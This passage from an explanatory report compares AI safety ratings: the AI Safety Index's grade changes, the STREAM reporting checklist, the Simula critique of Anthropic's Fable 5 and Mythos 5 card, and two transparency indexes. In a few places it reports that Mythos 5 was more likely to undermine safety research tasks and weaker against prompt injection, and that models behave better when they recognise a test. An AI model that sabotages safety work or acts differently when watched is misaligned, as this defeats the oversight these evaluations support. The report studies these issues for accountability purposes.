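Some other grade changes are hard to reconcile with the reviewers' comments. In July they criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping commitments to pause development. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, and Meta's from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell.

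This is less contradictory than it looks, because reviewers also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. They also praised Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm. Anthropic's score had been 2.65 in December, so a rise of 0.05 would have been enough for the B-. But a reader who took the higher grade to mean that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger would be wrong.

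Google DeepMind gained at least 0.4 points for Information Sharing, rising from a C to a B-. The published comments on the company in this domain are mostly critical, describing it as "largely uncooperative on policy." The institute found that the company did not disclose its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or a specification of how its models should behave. The institute did not publish a reason for the higher grade, though it may have had a good one.

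DeepSeek had the largest reversal. Its overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, a larger rise and a larger fall than any of the top three companies had after July 2025. In December the institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking out more about risks and the company with contributing to safety standards. It still advised DeepSeek to start publishing basic model evaluations, and when a company publishes this little, its score depends heavily on how reviewers interpret the missing information.

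### Different reviewers and indicators

The panel also changed. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for the December 2025 edition. By July 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer on the panel, and Robert Trager had joined. The other six reviewers took part in both of these editions.

Replacing one reviewer can change a grade even if the other reviewers' scores stay the same. Anthropic's 3.18 for Risk Assessment in December is the average of one A- and three Bs. If the reviewer who gave the A- were replaced by one who gave a C, the average would fall to 2.75, a B-. Anthropic's actual grade fell one step further, so a single replacement of this kind would not fully explain the drop.

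Each reviewer has more influence on a domain's score when the panel is smaller. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain. All eight Current Harms scores in that edition could each be the average of exactly three grades, so that domain may have had only three reviewers.

Current Harms is also the domain where the indicators changed most. The Future of Life Institute used 34 indicators in July 2025 and kept 32 for the next edition. It dropped two robustness tests, by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and used benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety instead. It also added indicators to the Information Sharing domain that cover voluntary commitments. Both new indicators in July 2026 were in Current Harms. Meta's fall in this domain from D+ to D- may therefore be due more to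 the new indicator on incidents than to anything Meta did after December. The reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

The other five domains had the same indicators in the last two editions, so those editions are the best pair to compare. Even between them, a change of a few hundredths in the overall score means nothing by itself. A change of half a point is worth investigating, especially when the institute can point to a new document or a missing survey. Reviewers use absolute standards, so adding Mistral did not affect the other companies' grades. However, adding or removing companies can change a company's rank.

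### Can the Chinese companies be compared fairly?

US companies often publish voluntary safety commitments. Chinese companies face more government requirements and have less reason to publish their own policies. The Future of Life Institute says it is not obvious whether a company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise or to follow a draft law or standard that has not taken effect, as is common in China.

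Since December 2025, the Index has included notes for reviewers on Chinese regulation in each domain. The notes distinguish binding national rules, local rules, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. National rules matter most, and they require companies to register algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Voluntary standards can matter almost as much in practice, because regulators refer to them when deciding whether a company has complied with the law.

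These notes help in some domains. Chinese companies must watermark AI-generated content and report incidents, and in December the reviewers credited them for both. A reviewer who looked only for voluntary policies would have missed these requirements.

The rules described in the notes are a much weaker defense for the companies on Risk Assessment, and none explains why the companies have published no results. According to the institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the most severe risks from advanced AI or specifies how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous capabilities, but its testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but its rule doesn't apply to the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

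Several indicators also fit Western companies better. In Information Sharing, one covers reports to a G7 process and another covers the EU's code of practice. In July 2026 the institute added laws from California, New York and Illinois to the background material, though it told reviewers not to grade against any of it.

The reviewers' attitude seems to have changed more than the law did. In December, when the notes first appeared, DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and Z.ai gained 0.50, and the institute praised Chinese regulation for giving companies stronger baseline accountability. The July edition still included the notes, but both companies lost points. This time the institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than leadership on safety, and one commenter called relying entirely on government guidance for existential safety "complete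 passivity."

The grades fairly compare how much evidence each company gives the public, but not how carefully companies in different legal systems behave, particularly where a Chinese company reports to a regulator instead of the public. Nationality does not explain the low grades, though. Mistral, based in the EU, came last in July, and xAI finished below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### The models behind the grades

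These were the flagship models in the last two editions:

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta | none listed | Muse Spark |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | GLM-5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-Max | Qwen 3.5 Max |
| DeepSeek | R1 | V4 |
| Mistral | not graded | Mistral Large 3 |

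The December grades were out of date when they appeared because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on November 8, too early to consider Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

In 2026, developers again released new models after the institute's cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and the US government ordered the company to suspend it within days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, two days after Axios reported the new grades. Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 were also out by July 21, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

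Risk Assessment grades become outdated much faster than governance grades, which can remain informative after a new model comes out because a company's structure and whistleblower policy may not change. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.1, and no grade in the Index yet reflects those models' system cards.

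## STREAM and other ratings of how well a system card reports its tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) introduced STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a checklist of 28 criteria for grading how well a system card reports its chemical and biological tests. Readers can use it to grade that part of a new card without waiting for the next AI Safety Index. Companies can use it when they write a card, and the paper includes a three-page template for them. Righetti, one of the paper's eight authors, had written an earlier checklist for such tests, and the group revised its drafts after hearing from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

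STREAM grades only how tests are reported. A card can meet every criterion even if the tests are badly flawed, as long as it contains what an expert would need to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues chose this limit partly to keep the standard easy to use and partly because grading the tests would require some agreement on how to interpret the results, which they saw little of among experts. They warn readers not to use a STREAM grade to judge whether a model is safe.

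### What a card has to include

| Category | Criteria | What the card has to tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What danger the test relates to, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are and in what format, who wrote the answer key, and how people or an automatic grader marked the answers |
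| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers drew out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their margin of error, and results under other testing conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people do on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what to use instead |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, what it expects next, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed |

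An ordinary test has to meet at most 23 of the 28 criteria, and a multiple-choice test without a human comparison has to meet only 19. Three of the criteria on test construction apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when an automatic grader does. Neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Three of the baseline criteria apply when the company compares the model with people, and the other two when it doesn't. People rating a system card judge the first five categories separately for each test, and results interpretation once for the whole card.

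Each criterion has a minimum requirement and some further details. A card earns half a point if it meets the whole minimum, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the further details. Otherwise it earns nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate every criterion with a model answer, and some of the answers describe an invented model called Apex 2.7, whose average score on a test is 47.3%. Under the criterion on uncertainty, different ways of reporting that score would earn different credit:

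| What the card states | Credit |
|---|---|
| Average score of 47.3% | 0 |
| Average score of 47.3%, from 10 runs of the test | 0 |
| Average score of 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% | 0.5 |
| The score, the confidence interval and the number of runs | 1 |

(A confidence interval is a range that probably contains the true average.) The second version gets no credit because the number of runs is one of the further details, which can't make up for a missing minimum requirement.

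The other example answers, read together as a single report, give a good reason for demanding so much detail. Under standard conditions the invented model scores 47.3%, well below the 62% average of the 15 experts who took the test. Its score rises to 52.6% with extra scaffolding, which is software that helps a model organize its work, and to 63.7% with the scaffolding, more time and the best of five attempts. A card that printed only the model's 47.3% and 63.7% scores would suggest a very different risk from one that printed only the 47.3% score and the expert average.

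STREAM does not weight its criteria or calculate a total score, and suggests displaying the grades in a chart. It considers a card too thin for independent scrutiny if the card misses full credit on any criterion that applies. It still awards half points because some information is more useful to outsiders than none.

They also count only what is in the card. If the researchers who built a test published human scores in their own paper, a company gets credit for those scores only if its card repeats them. This rule is meant to give readers all the evidence in one place. Under it, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose credit for any detail that appears only in the Gemini 3 Pro report, whereas the Future of Life Institute's staff used both documents.

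### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little for a useful comparison. The cards were written before STREAM came out, so the grades don't measure whether the companies tried to follow it.

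Two researchers usually graded each test separately, and then all three met to settle their differences, occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first round for Gemini, because they lacked time. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing. STREAM's makers had tried to minimize subjective judgment, but Reed and colleagues found that some was unavoidable and thought reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

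For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria a card met at least partly. They did not give the developers overall scores.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (biology research tasks), its best result | 11 of 23 | 48% |
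| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions and a weapons knowledge test, its joint best results | 5 of 19 each | 26% |

Google was clearly behind, but these numbers don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic did better. The totals of 20 and 23 may have been swapped. OpenAI had turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test, so the three grading criteria should apply to it, while LAB-Bench questions are normally multiple choice. Switching the totals would put Anthropic's test ahead by the same margin.

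A company can learn more from the differences between tests in its own card than from its rank, because the differences show what it already knows how to report. All three cards included a version of SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals, and Google did the reverse. Each company could have improved its card by adding a few figures of the kind a competitor reported.

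Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any of the cards achieved on each criterion. A card with those grades would fully meet 8 of the 23 criteria, partly meet another 8 and fail 7. Under STREAM's point system, it would score 8 + (8 × 0.5) = 12 out of 23, or 52%. Companies could therefore improve their cards a good deal by borrowing from each other, but these cards gave them no example of how to fully meet the other 15 criteria.

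Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The virology comparison gives Gemini an advantage, though, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

### What all three cards left out

None of the cards included a sample question with an answer, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the same companies was the last of these omissions.

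A sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or whether a good answer was a brief summary or precise technical instructions. A high score would be much more worrying if the test required plans and precise instructions.

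Companies may have good reasons for some of these omissions. A question about a dangerous virus might help someone misuse the virus, and a published question can end up in a later model's training data, which would spoil the test. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. This carries little risk to the rest of the test. Details of elicitation are harder to publish, because they might help attackers and may be commercially valuable. For these, the researchers suggest giving the full account to an independent body, which can publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

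STREAM lets a company withhold sensitive information without losing credit if its card confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, received the information, and if that party provides a statement about it. This exception is sensible, but readers must then rely on the judgment of a body whose work they can't inspect either. It also helps only companies that have such a partner.

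Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not explaining what would have changed a conclusion. Reed and colleagues think the real obstacle is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together, which makes it hard to write a rule in advance. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally. The researchers ask only that a company give an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and the company could revise it later. That seems a modest request, since a company that cannot describe any such result has not explained what its tests are for.

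The study covers only three cards published within about ten weeks, and its authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their counts are from spring 2025 and aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies' current cards.

### Beyond chemistry and biology

McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cyberattacks and AI research. Extending it to other kinds of test is harder. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on human uplift trials. Researchers who had run such trials told them about problems that benchmarks don't have. Participants assigned to work without AI can go home and ask a chatbot, and one participant's mistake in a shared laboratory can contaminate another's samples.

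A later paper, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), is about experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI helped, which the evidence does not always support.

Several papers from 2026 check for other details that a card can leave out. One of STREAM's criteria is whether the card states which version of a model the company tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) shows why this matters, using the example of GPT-5, one of the most thoroughly documented models in its sample. OpenAI's 40-page card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main," but OpenAI offers developers dated versions of the model, and the card doesn't identify which of them produced the results. An auditor therefore can't match the safety scores to a version that anyone can use.

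*Evaluation Cards* (2026) examines whether published results include the settings needed to repeat a test. It found 213 results for GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks. Of these, 202 omitted the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, the maximum length of an answer, or both. Only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI, so at least 175 of the 186 from other organizations lacked a setting. Poor reporting is therefore not confined to developers. Three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because they had set up the test differently.

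*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) may be the closest counterpart to STREAM in another area of risk. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior. The paper uses five indicators to rate how openly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report on this monitoring, and marks each disclosure as full, partial or not reported. Unlike STREAM, it counts published research as well as system cards, although it may give only partial credit for something that appears in a research paper alone. It singles out OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first from any developer to report how much monitoring improves when the monitor can read the chain of thought. The paper also uses a scale from 1 to 5 that defines only the highest and lowest scores, and its authors call the resulting rankings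 indicative.

Another gap is models that a company uses internally, sometimes long before it publishes a card. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out a single format for reporting the risks of internal use under the Californian, New York and European rules. It is a guide for companies and regulators and does not grade anyone.

### Simula on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

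Simula, a Norwegian research organization, took a less formal approach in June 2026. Its Centre for AI Security and Safety analyzed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarized the findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The researchers, led by Michael Riegler, judged transparency, reporting practice and verifiability (whether outsiders could check the results), but did not test the models. The summary contains no scores or ranking, and the three headings are much broader than STREAM's criteria, so another team could easily reach different conclusions from the same cards.

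The main problem was that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results were hard to verify. They depended on the company's own testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public could not use. More detail in the card would not solve this. For example, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model's safeguards blocked some test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so outside testers had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure. They could not test Mythos 5 at all because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

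Simula found similar obstacles in the cards from OpenAI and Google. It thought Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its model compared with competitors' models, and about contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training. But it also criticized Anthropic for leaving out some details about contamination that its earlier cards had disclosed. A scorecard that only compares companies with each other would not show that change.

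The researchers objected most strongly to how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic included these results in the card, but Simula thought it had placed them inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

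This is a useful addition to a checklist, because a STREAM grader would give the same credit for a result whether the company put it in the opening summary or on page 150. The sevenfold increase calls for some caution, though, because Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 7% would mean something different from one from 10% to 70%.

Simula also complained about what it called a covert safeguard, a measure that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Anthropic may already have been changing this. In a changelog dated June 11, two days after it published the card, Anthropic noted that the previous version of the card had described the "initial version" of its safeguards on the development of frontier language models.

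In August, Simula's *State of AI in Norway* advised organizations not to treat system cards as independent assurance of safety. It recommended that anyone using a model for high-risk work test it in their own setting.

### Full marks for a weak test

A company could earn an excellent STREAM grade with poor tests, because several criteria give full credit for admitting that the company did not do something. A brief explanation is enough if nobody checked the automatic grader against human experts or tried other testing conditions. The company must state whether it registered its thresholds in advance, but "no" is an acceptable answer. It must also state how long staff had to consider the results before release, and "four hours" would earn the full point, even though McCaslin and colleagues regard such a short time as a sign of hurried risk management.

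Something similar happened with the virology test in the o3 card. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the version with one correct answer per question, but that version was too easy to show o3's improvement over o1. OpenAI could not have noted that its method differed from the one SecureBio recommended, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out.

The argument for STREAM is that bad tests are easier to criticize once a company has described them fully. A virologist who reads that a test had 20 multiple-choice questions, no tools and one attempt per question can dismiss a low score at once, but without those details could only be suspicious of it. This is a good reason to want high STREAM grades if someone with the right knowledge then reads the card. A member of the public who sees only the grade can't tell whether the tests were any good.

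The defense also depends on the company reporting the flaw that matters. STREAM asks for major limitations only "where applicable," and it acknowledges that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a company has ignored such a request. The company may also not know about the flaw. When Simula tested 21 language models with a simulated user who kept insisting and rephrasing, models often gave a correct answer and then abandoned it. A company could report a test with one question per conversation in perfect detail without discovering this problem.

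Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this awareness appeared to shape the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavior audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits the company for measuring this but objects that it gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction. A checklist could reward Anthropic for disclosing the 43% figure, even though the figure doesn't tell readers how far to discount the audit's other results.

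STREAM may also make simple tests slightly more attractive to developers. An open-ended test with expert graders has to meet more criteria than a multiple-choice test, so it can lose credit in more ways. An uplift trial earns no credit because the standard doesn't cover it. Yet open-ended tests and uplift trials are often the ones that best resemble a real attack. The effect is probably small while no company is close to full marks, but it would grow if regulators or customers began to treat the grade as a target.

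Judging the tests themselves requires a different standard. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations, covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, run experiments on elicitation, and find errors in the testing software. A grader could use such advice to judge whether a company's test was good, but usually only if the card met most of STREAM's criteria. The three cards from spring 2025 lacked much of the necessary information.

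## Two ratings that count what developers disclose

STREAM requires a lot of detail about one kind of test. Two other ratings cover many more subjects in less detail and count how many a company has addressed. A team of academics from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index and scores it by hand. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as Claude and Gemini, that companies build into many products. The AI Transparency Atlas uses language models to do the scoring.

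### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Index, which came out in December 2025. The Index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough, with no partial credit.

Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, including data, human labor, computing power, energy and money. A company earns one of these points by naming its five largest sources of licensed data, and another by explaining how it pays the people who produce training data, where they live and what protections they have. Thirty indicators concern the model itself, such as its design, abilities, risks and release. The last 36 concern what happens afterward, such as how many people use each product, which governments have contracts for the model and how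 the company protects whistleblowers. Most of these subjects lie outside a system card, so a company can publish an excellent card and still get a low score.

In spring 2025 the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report covering every indicator and had four weeks to do it, or up to six with an extension. The team wrote reports on six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, using only what those companies had made public. The other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or did not answer, and have no score. One said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

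Two members of the team scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments. Two people who awarded points at random, at the Index's average rate of about 41%, would agree about half the time:

0.41² + 0.59² = 0.52

The agreement is therefore good evidence that the indicators are clear enough to apply consistently. The scorers still disagreed at first on about 11 indicators per company, more than the gap between Google's total and OpenAI's. They settled these by discussion and sent the results to the companies for comment.

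### The December 2025 results

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes a project to encourage developers to share more and to track whether they do. Ten companies averaged 37 points in that first edition, and the best scored 54. In the second edition, in May 2024, the average was 58 and the best score was 85. By then companies were writing their own reports for the team and using them to release information that had not been public. In 2025 the average fell to 41.

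| Company | Model | Total (of 100) | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
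| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

The three leaders sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model and was the only company to let outsiders examine its training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most 3 of the 34. Companies have commercial and legal reasons for this secrecy. Google told the team that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its methods, and several developers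 face copyright lawsuits over training data.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) emphasizes the 17-point fall in the average score since 2024. That comparison exaggerates the change. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points on average. The rest of the fall comes from changes in the list of companies, including four newcomers that averaged 21.5. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are also new, and only 9 are unchanged.

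Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also described how it used reviewers and automated systems to catch people who broke its usage rules. Wan and colleagues found little on the subject in the o3 card beyond a statement that the model can refuse to generate some images. Meta, whose total fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4.

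### The part that overlaps with system cards

Fourteen of the indicators cover the core of a system card. Four are about capabilities, five about risks and five about mitigations, the measures a company takes to reduce those risks. On the ten for risks and mitigations, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for second with 7, behind IBM with 9. Google scored 3, Meta 1 and xAI 0. Overall, OpenAI came seventh, six points behind Google and 11 behind Anthropic. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from the other indicators.

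Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Google probably lost this point because it published its Gemini 2.5 model card late, and results published after release don't count. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were also the only companies to publish evidence of how well their mitigations worked. No company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

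The totals imply that only IBM and Writer earned the point for naming outsiders who evaluated the model before release. The Index has no half marks, so a company that names only some of its outside evaluators could score the same as one that names none.

On capabilities, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each earned only one point, for publishing test results. Alibaba and Meta earned a second point for listing the abilities they had specifically trained for. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

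### Points for taking part

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. One explanation is that secretive companies are less likely to volunteer to write one. Another is that a company writing its own report can add information that the team could not have found, such as an organization chart.

Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators where a report makes little difference, because a company can earn the point only by releasing something publicly, such as a change log or the model's trained parameters. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so participating seems to have raised companies' totals considerably.

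Companies also raised their scores by commenting on the drafts. They clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by nearly 10 points on average, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. Anthropic wrote no report but did reply to its draft scores, so its score reflects more cooperation than xAI's does.

This is partly what the Index is meant to achieve, since the new information becomes public. It also means a low total can reflect a company's unwillingness to spend staff time on the exercise. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. If that share keeps falling, the team will have to rely more on its own searches, and scores from different years will become harder to compare.

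### Scoring by language model

The *AI Transparency Atlas* needs no cooperation from companies and hardly any human labor. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) began by reading documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which makes it hard for a person or a program to find the same facts in two cards.

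They then designed a standard list of contents, drawing on Stanford's Index and the documentation requirements in the EU AI Act. It has eight sections with fixed weights:

| Section | Weight | Items with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception (4% each) |
| Critical risk | 20% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk (5%), cyber risk (5%) |
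| Model details | 15% | Architecture (4%), overview (3%) |
| Model data | 15% | Training dataset (7%), data processing (6%) |
| Intended use | 10% | Main uses (5%), uses the model is not meant for (3%) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Inputs, outputs and token count (2% each) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware and software (2% each) |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | A single item |

Mamirov and colleagues describe the list as having 23 subsections, but their table of weights contains 36, and they don't explain the difference. Safety evaluation and critical risk make up 45% of the total weight, so the Atlas is closer to the subject matter of a system card than Stanford's Index is. Some of the smaller weights are odd. Naming the organization that developed the model and reporting the results of red-teaming are each worth 1%.

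To score a model, the program writes search queries for each item on the list, such as jailbreaks, and sends them to Perplexity, a commercial search service. Perplexity returns passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the passages separately, and each labels the item "detailed" if the information is specific and substantive, "mentioned" if it is vague, or "absent." The majority label determines the credit for that item, and the program combines the results using the weights.

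Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The 2025 edition of Stanford's Index took its team a year, although that included redesigning the indicators and talking to companies.

Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. A caption in the paper adds Meta to the leading group. xAI's high score is surprising because, as Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, xAI received 14 out of 100 from Stanford's team that month and some of the Future of Life Institute's worst grades.

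The biggest gaps were in safety. Because of missing or vague information, the models together lost 148 points on deception (74% of those available), 124 on hallucinations (62%) and 116 on child safety (58%). Each of these items is worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50 models.

Critical risk carries 20% of the total score, so a company could write nothing about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety or privacy in that section and still score 80% if everything else was detailed. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does discuss risks of misuse, but a reader who saw only the percentage could not tell.

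### Did anyone check the automatic scores?

Mamirov and colleagues write that they "validated" the program on many types of model, including image models and both open and closed systems. This shows that the program can process varied documents, but not that its labels are correct. Checking the labels would require people to score a sample of the same models by hand and compare the results, and the paper reports no such comparison. It also does not name the three language models, state how much credit "mentioned" earns, or explain what happens when all three choose different labels.

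Voting does remove some errors. If each model mislabels an item with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3e² − 2e³

With *e* = 0.2, this comes to about 0.10, half the error rate of a single model. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because all three models read the same search results. If the search misses the relevant page of a long system card, all three will probably mark the item absent.

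Wan and colleagues ran an experiment that suggests how often this might happen. They built a search agent on Claude 4, and both the agent and people on the team looked for evidence on the six companies that had not written reports. On an average of 8 indicators per company, the agent missed information that the people had found, and on an average of 13 it found information that they had missed.

The agent did well on usage policies and other subjects where the evidence is scattered across many web pages. It did worst on data and computing, where the answer is often deep inside one long document, even though Wan and colleagues had told it to read whole PDFs instead of relying on search snippets. That is worrying for anyone scoring long system cards. Wan and colleagues also restricted the agent to the companies' own sites, so that it would not credit a company with something only a journalist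 had written. Mamirov and colleagues do not describe either precaution.

The agent sometimes returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and experts had to filter it out. Wan and colleagues concluded that such tools should assist human scorers, and they used no AI-generated scores in the Index. Their experiment supports the Atlas's use of automatic search, but not its use of language models to evaluate the evidence.

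The paper includes one informal check on the Atlas. When Mamirov and colleagues read the documents for the five leading models, they judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluation sections. Safety evaluation has the largest weight, yet they do not name OpenAI among the top scorers. Provider scores are averages, so older or smaller OpenAI models may have lowered the company's average. The search may also have missed parts of the card. Comparing the GPT-5 score with human scores for the same card would help explain the mismatch.

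### When a sentence counts as much as a study

Other people can repeat a count of disclosures, and a company that loses a point knows what to publish to get it back. Someone who disagrees with a score can look up the item and the evidence, which is impossible with the confidential grades behind the AI Safety Index. Counting also makes it easy to notice when a company stops disclosing something, as OpenAI did with the name of its computing provider.

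The main fault is that very different disclosures can earn the same credit. IBM and Anthropic each earned one point on the indicator for risk evaluation. IBM's report gave seven scores, each between 0.81 and 0.87, for problems such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information. None concerned biological weapons or automated AI research. (The scores that Wan and colleagues reproduce are for Granite 3.0, although the Index graded Granite 3.3.) Anthropic's card described dangerous capability evaluations in several areas at length.

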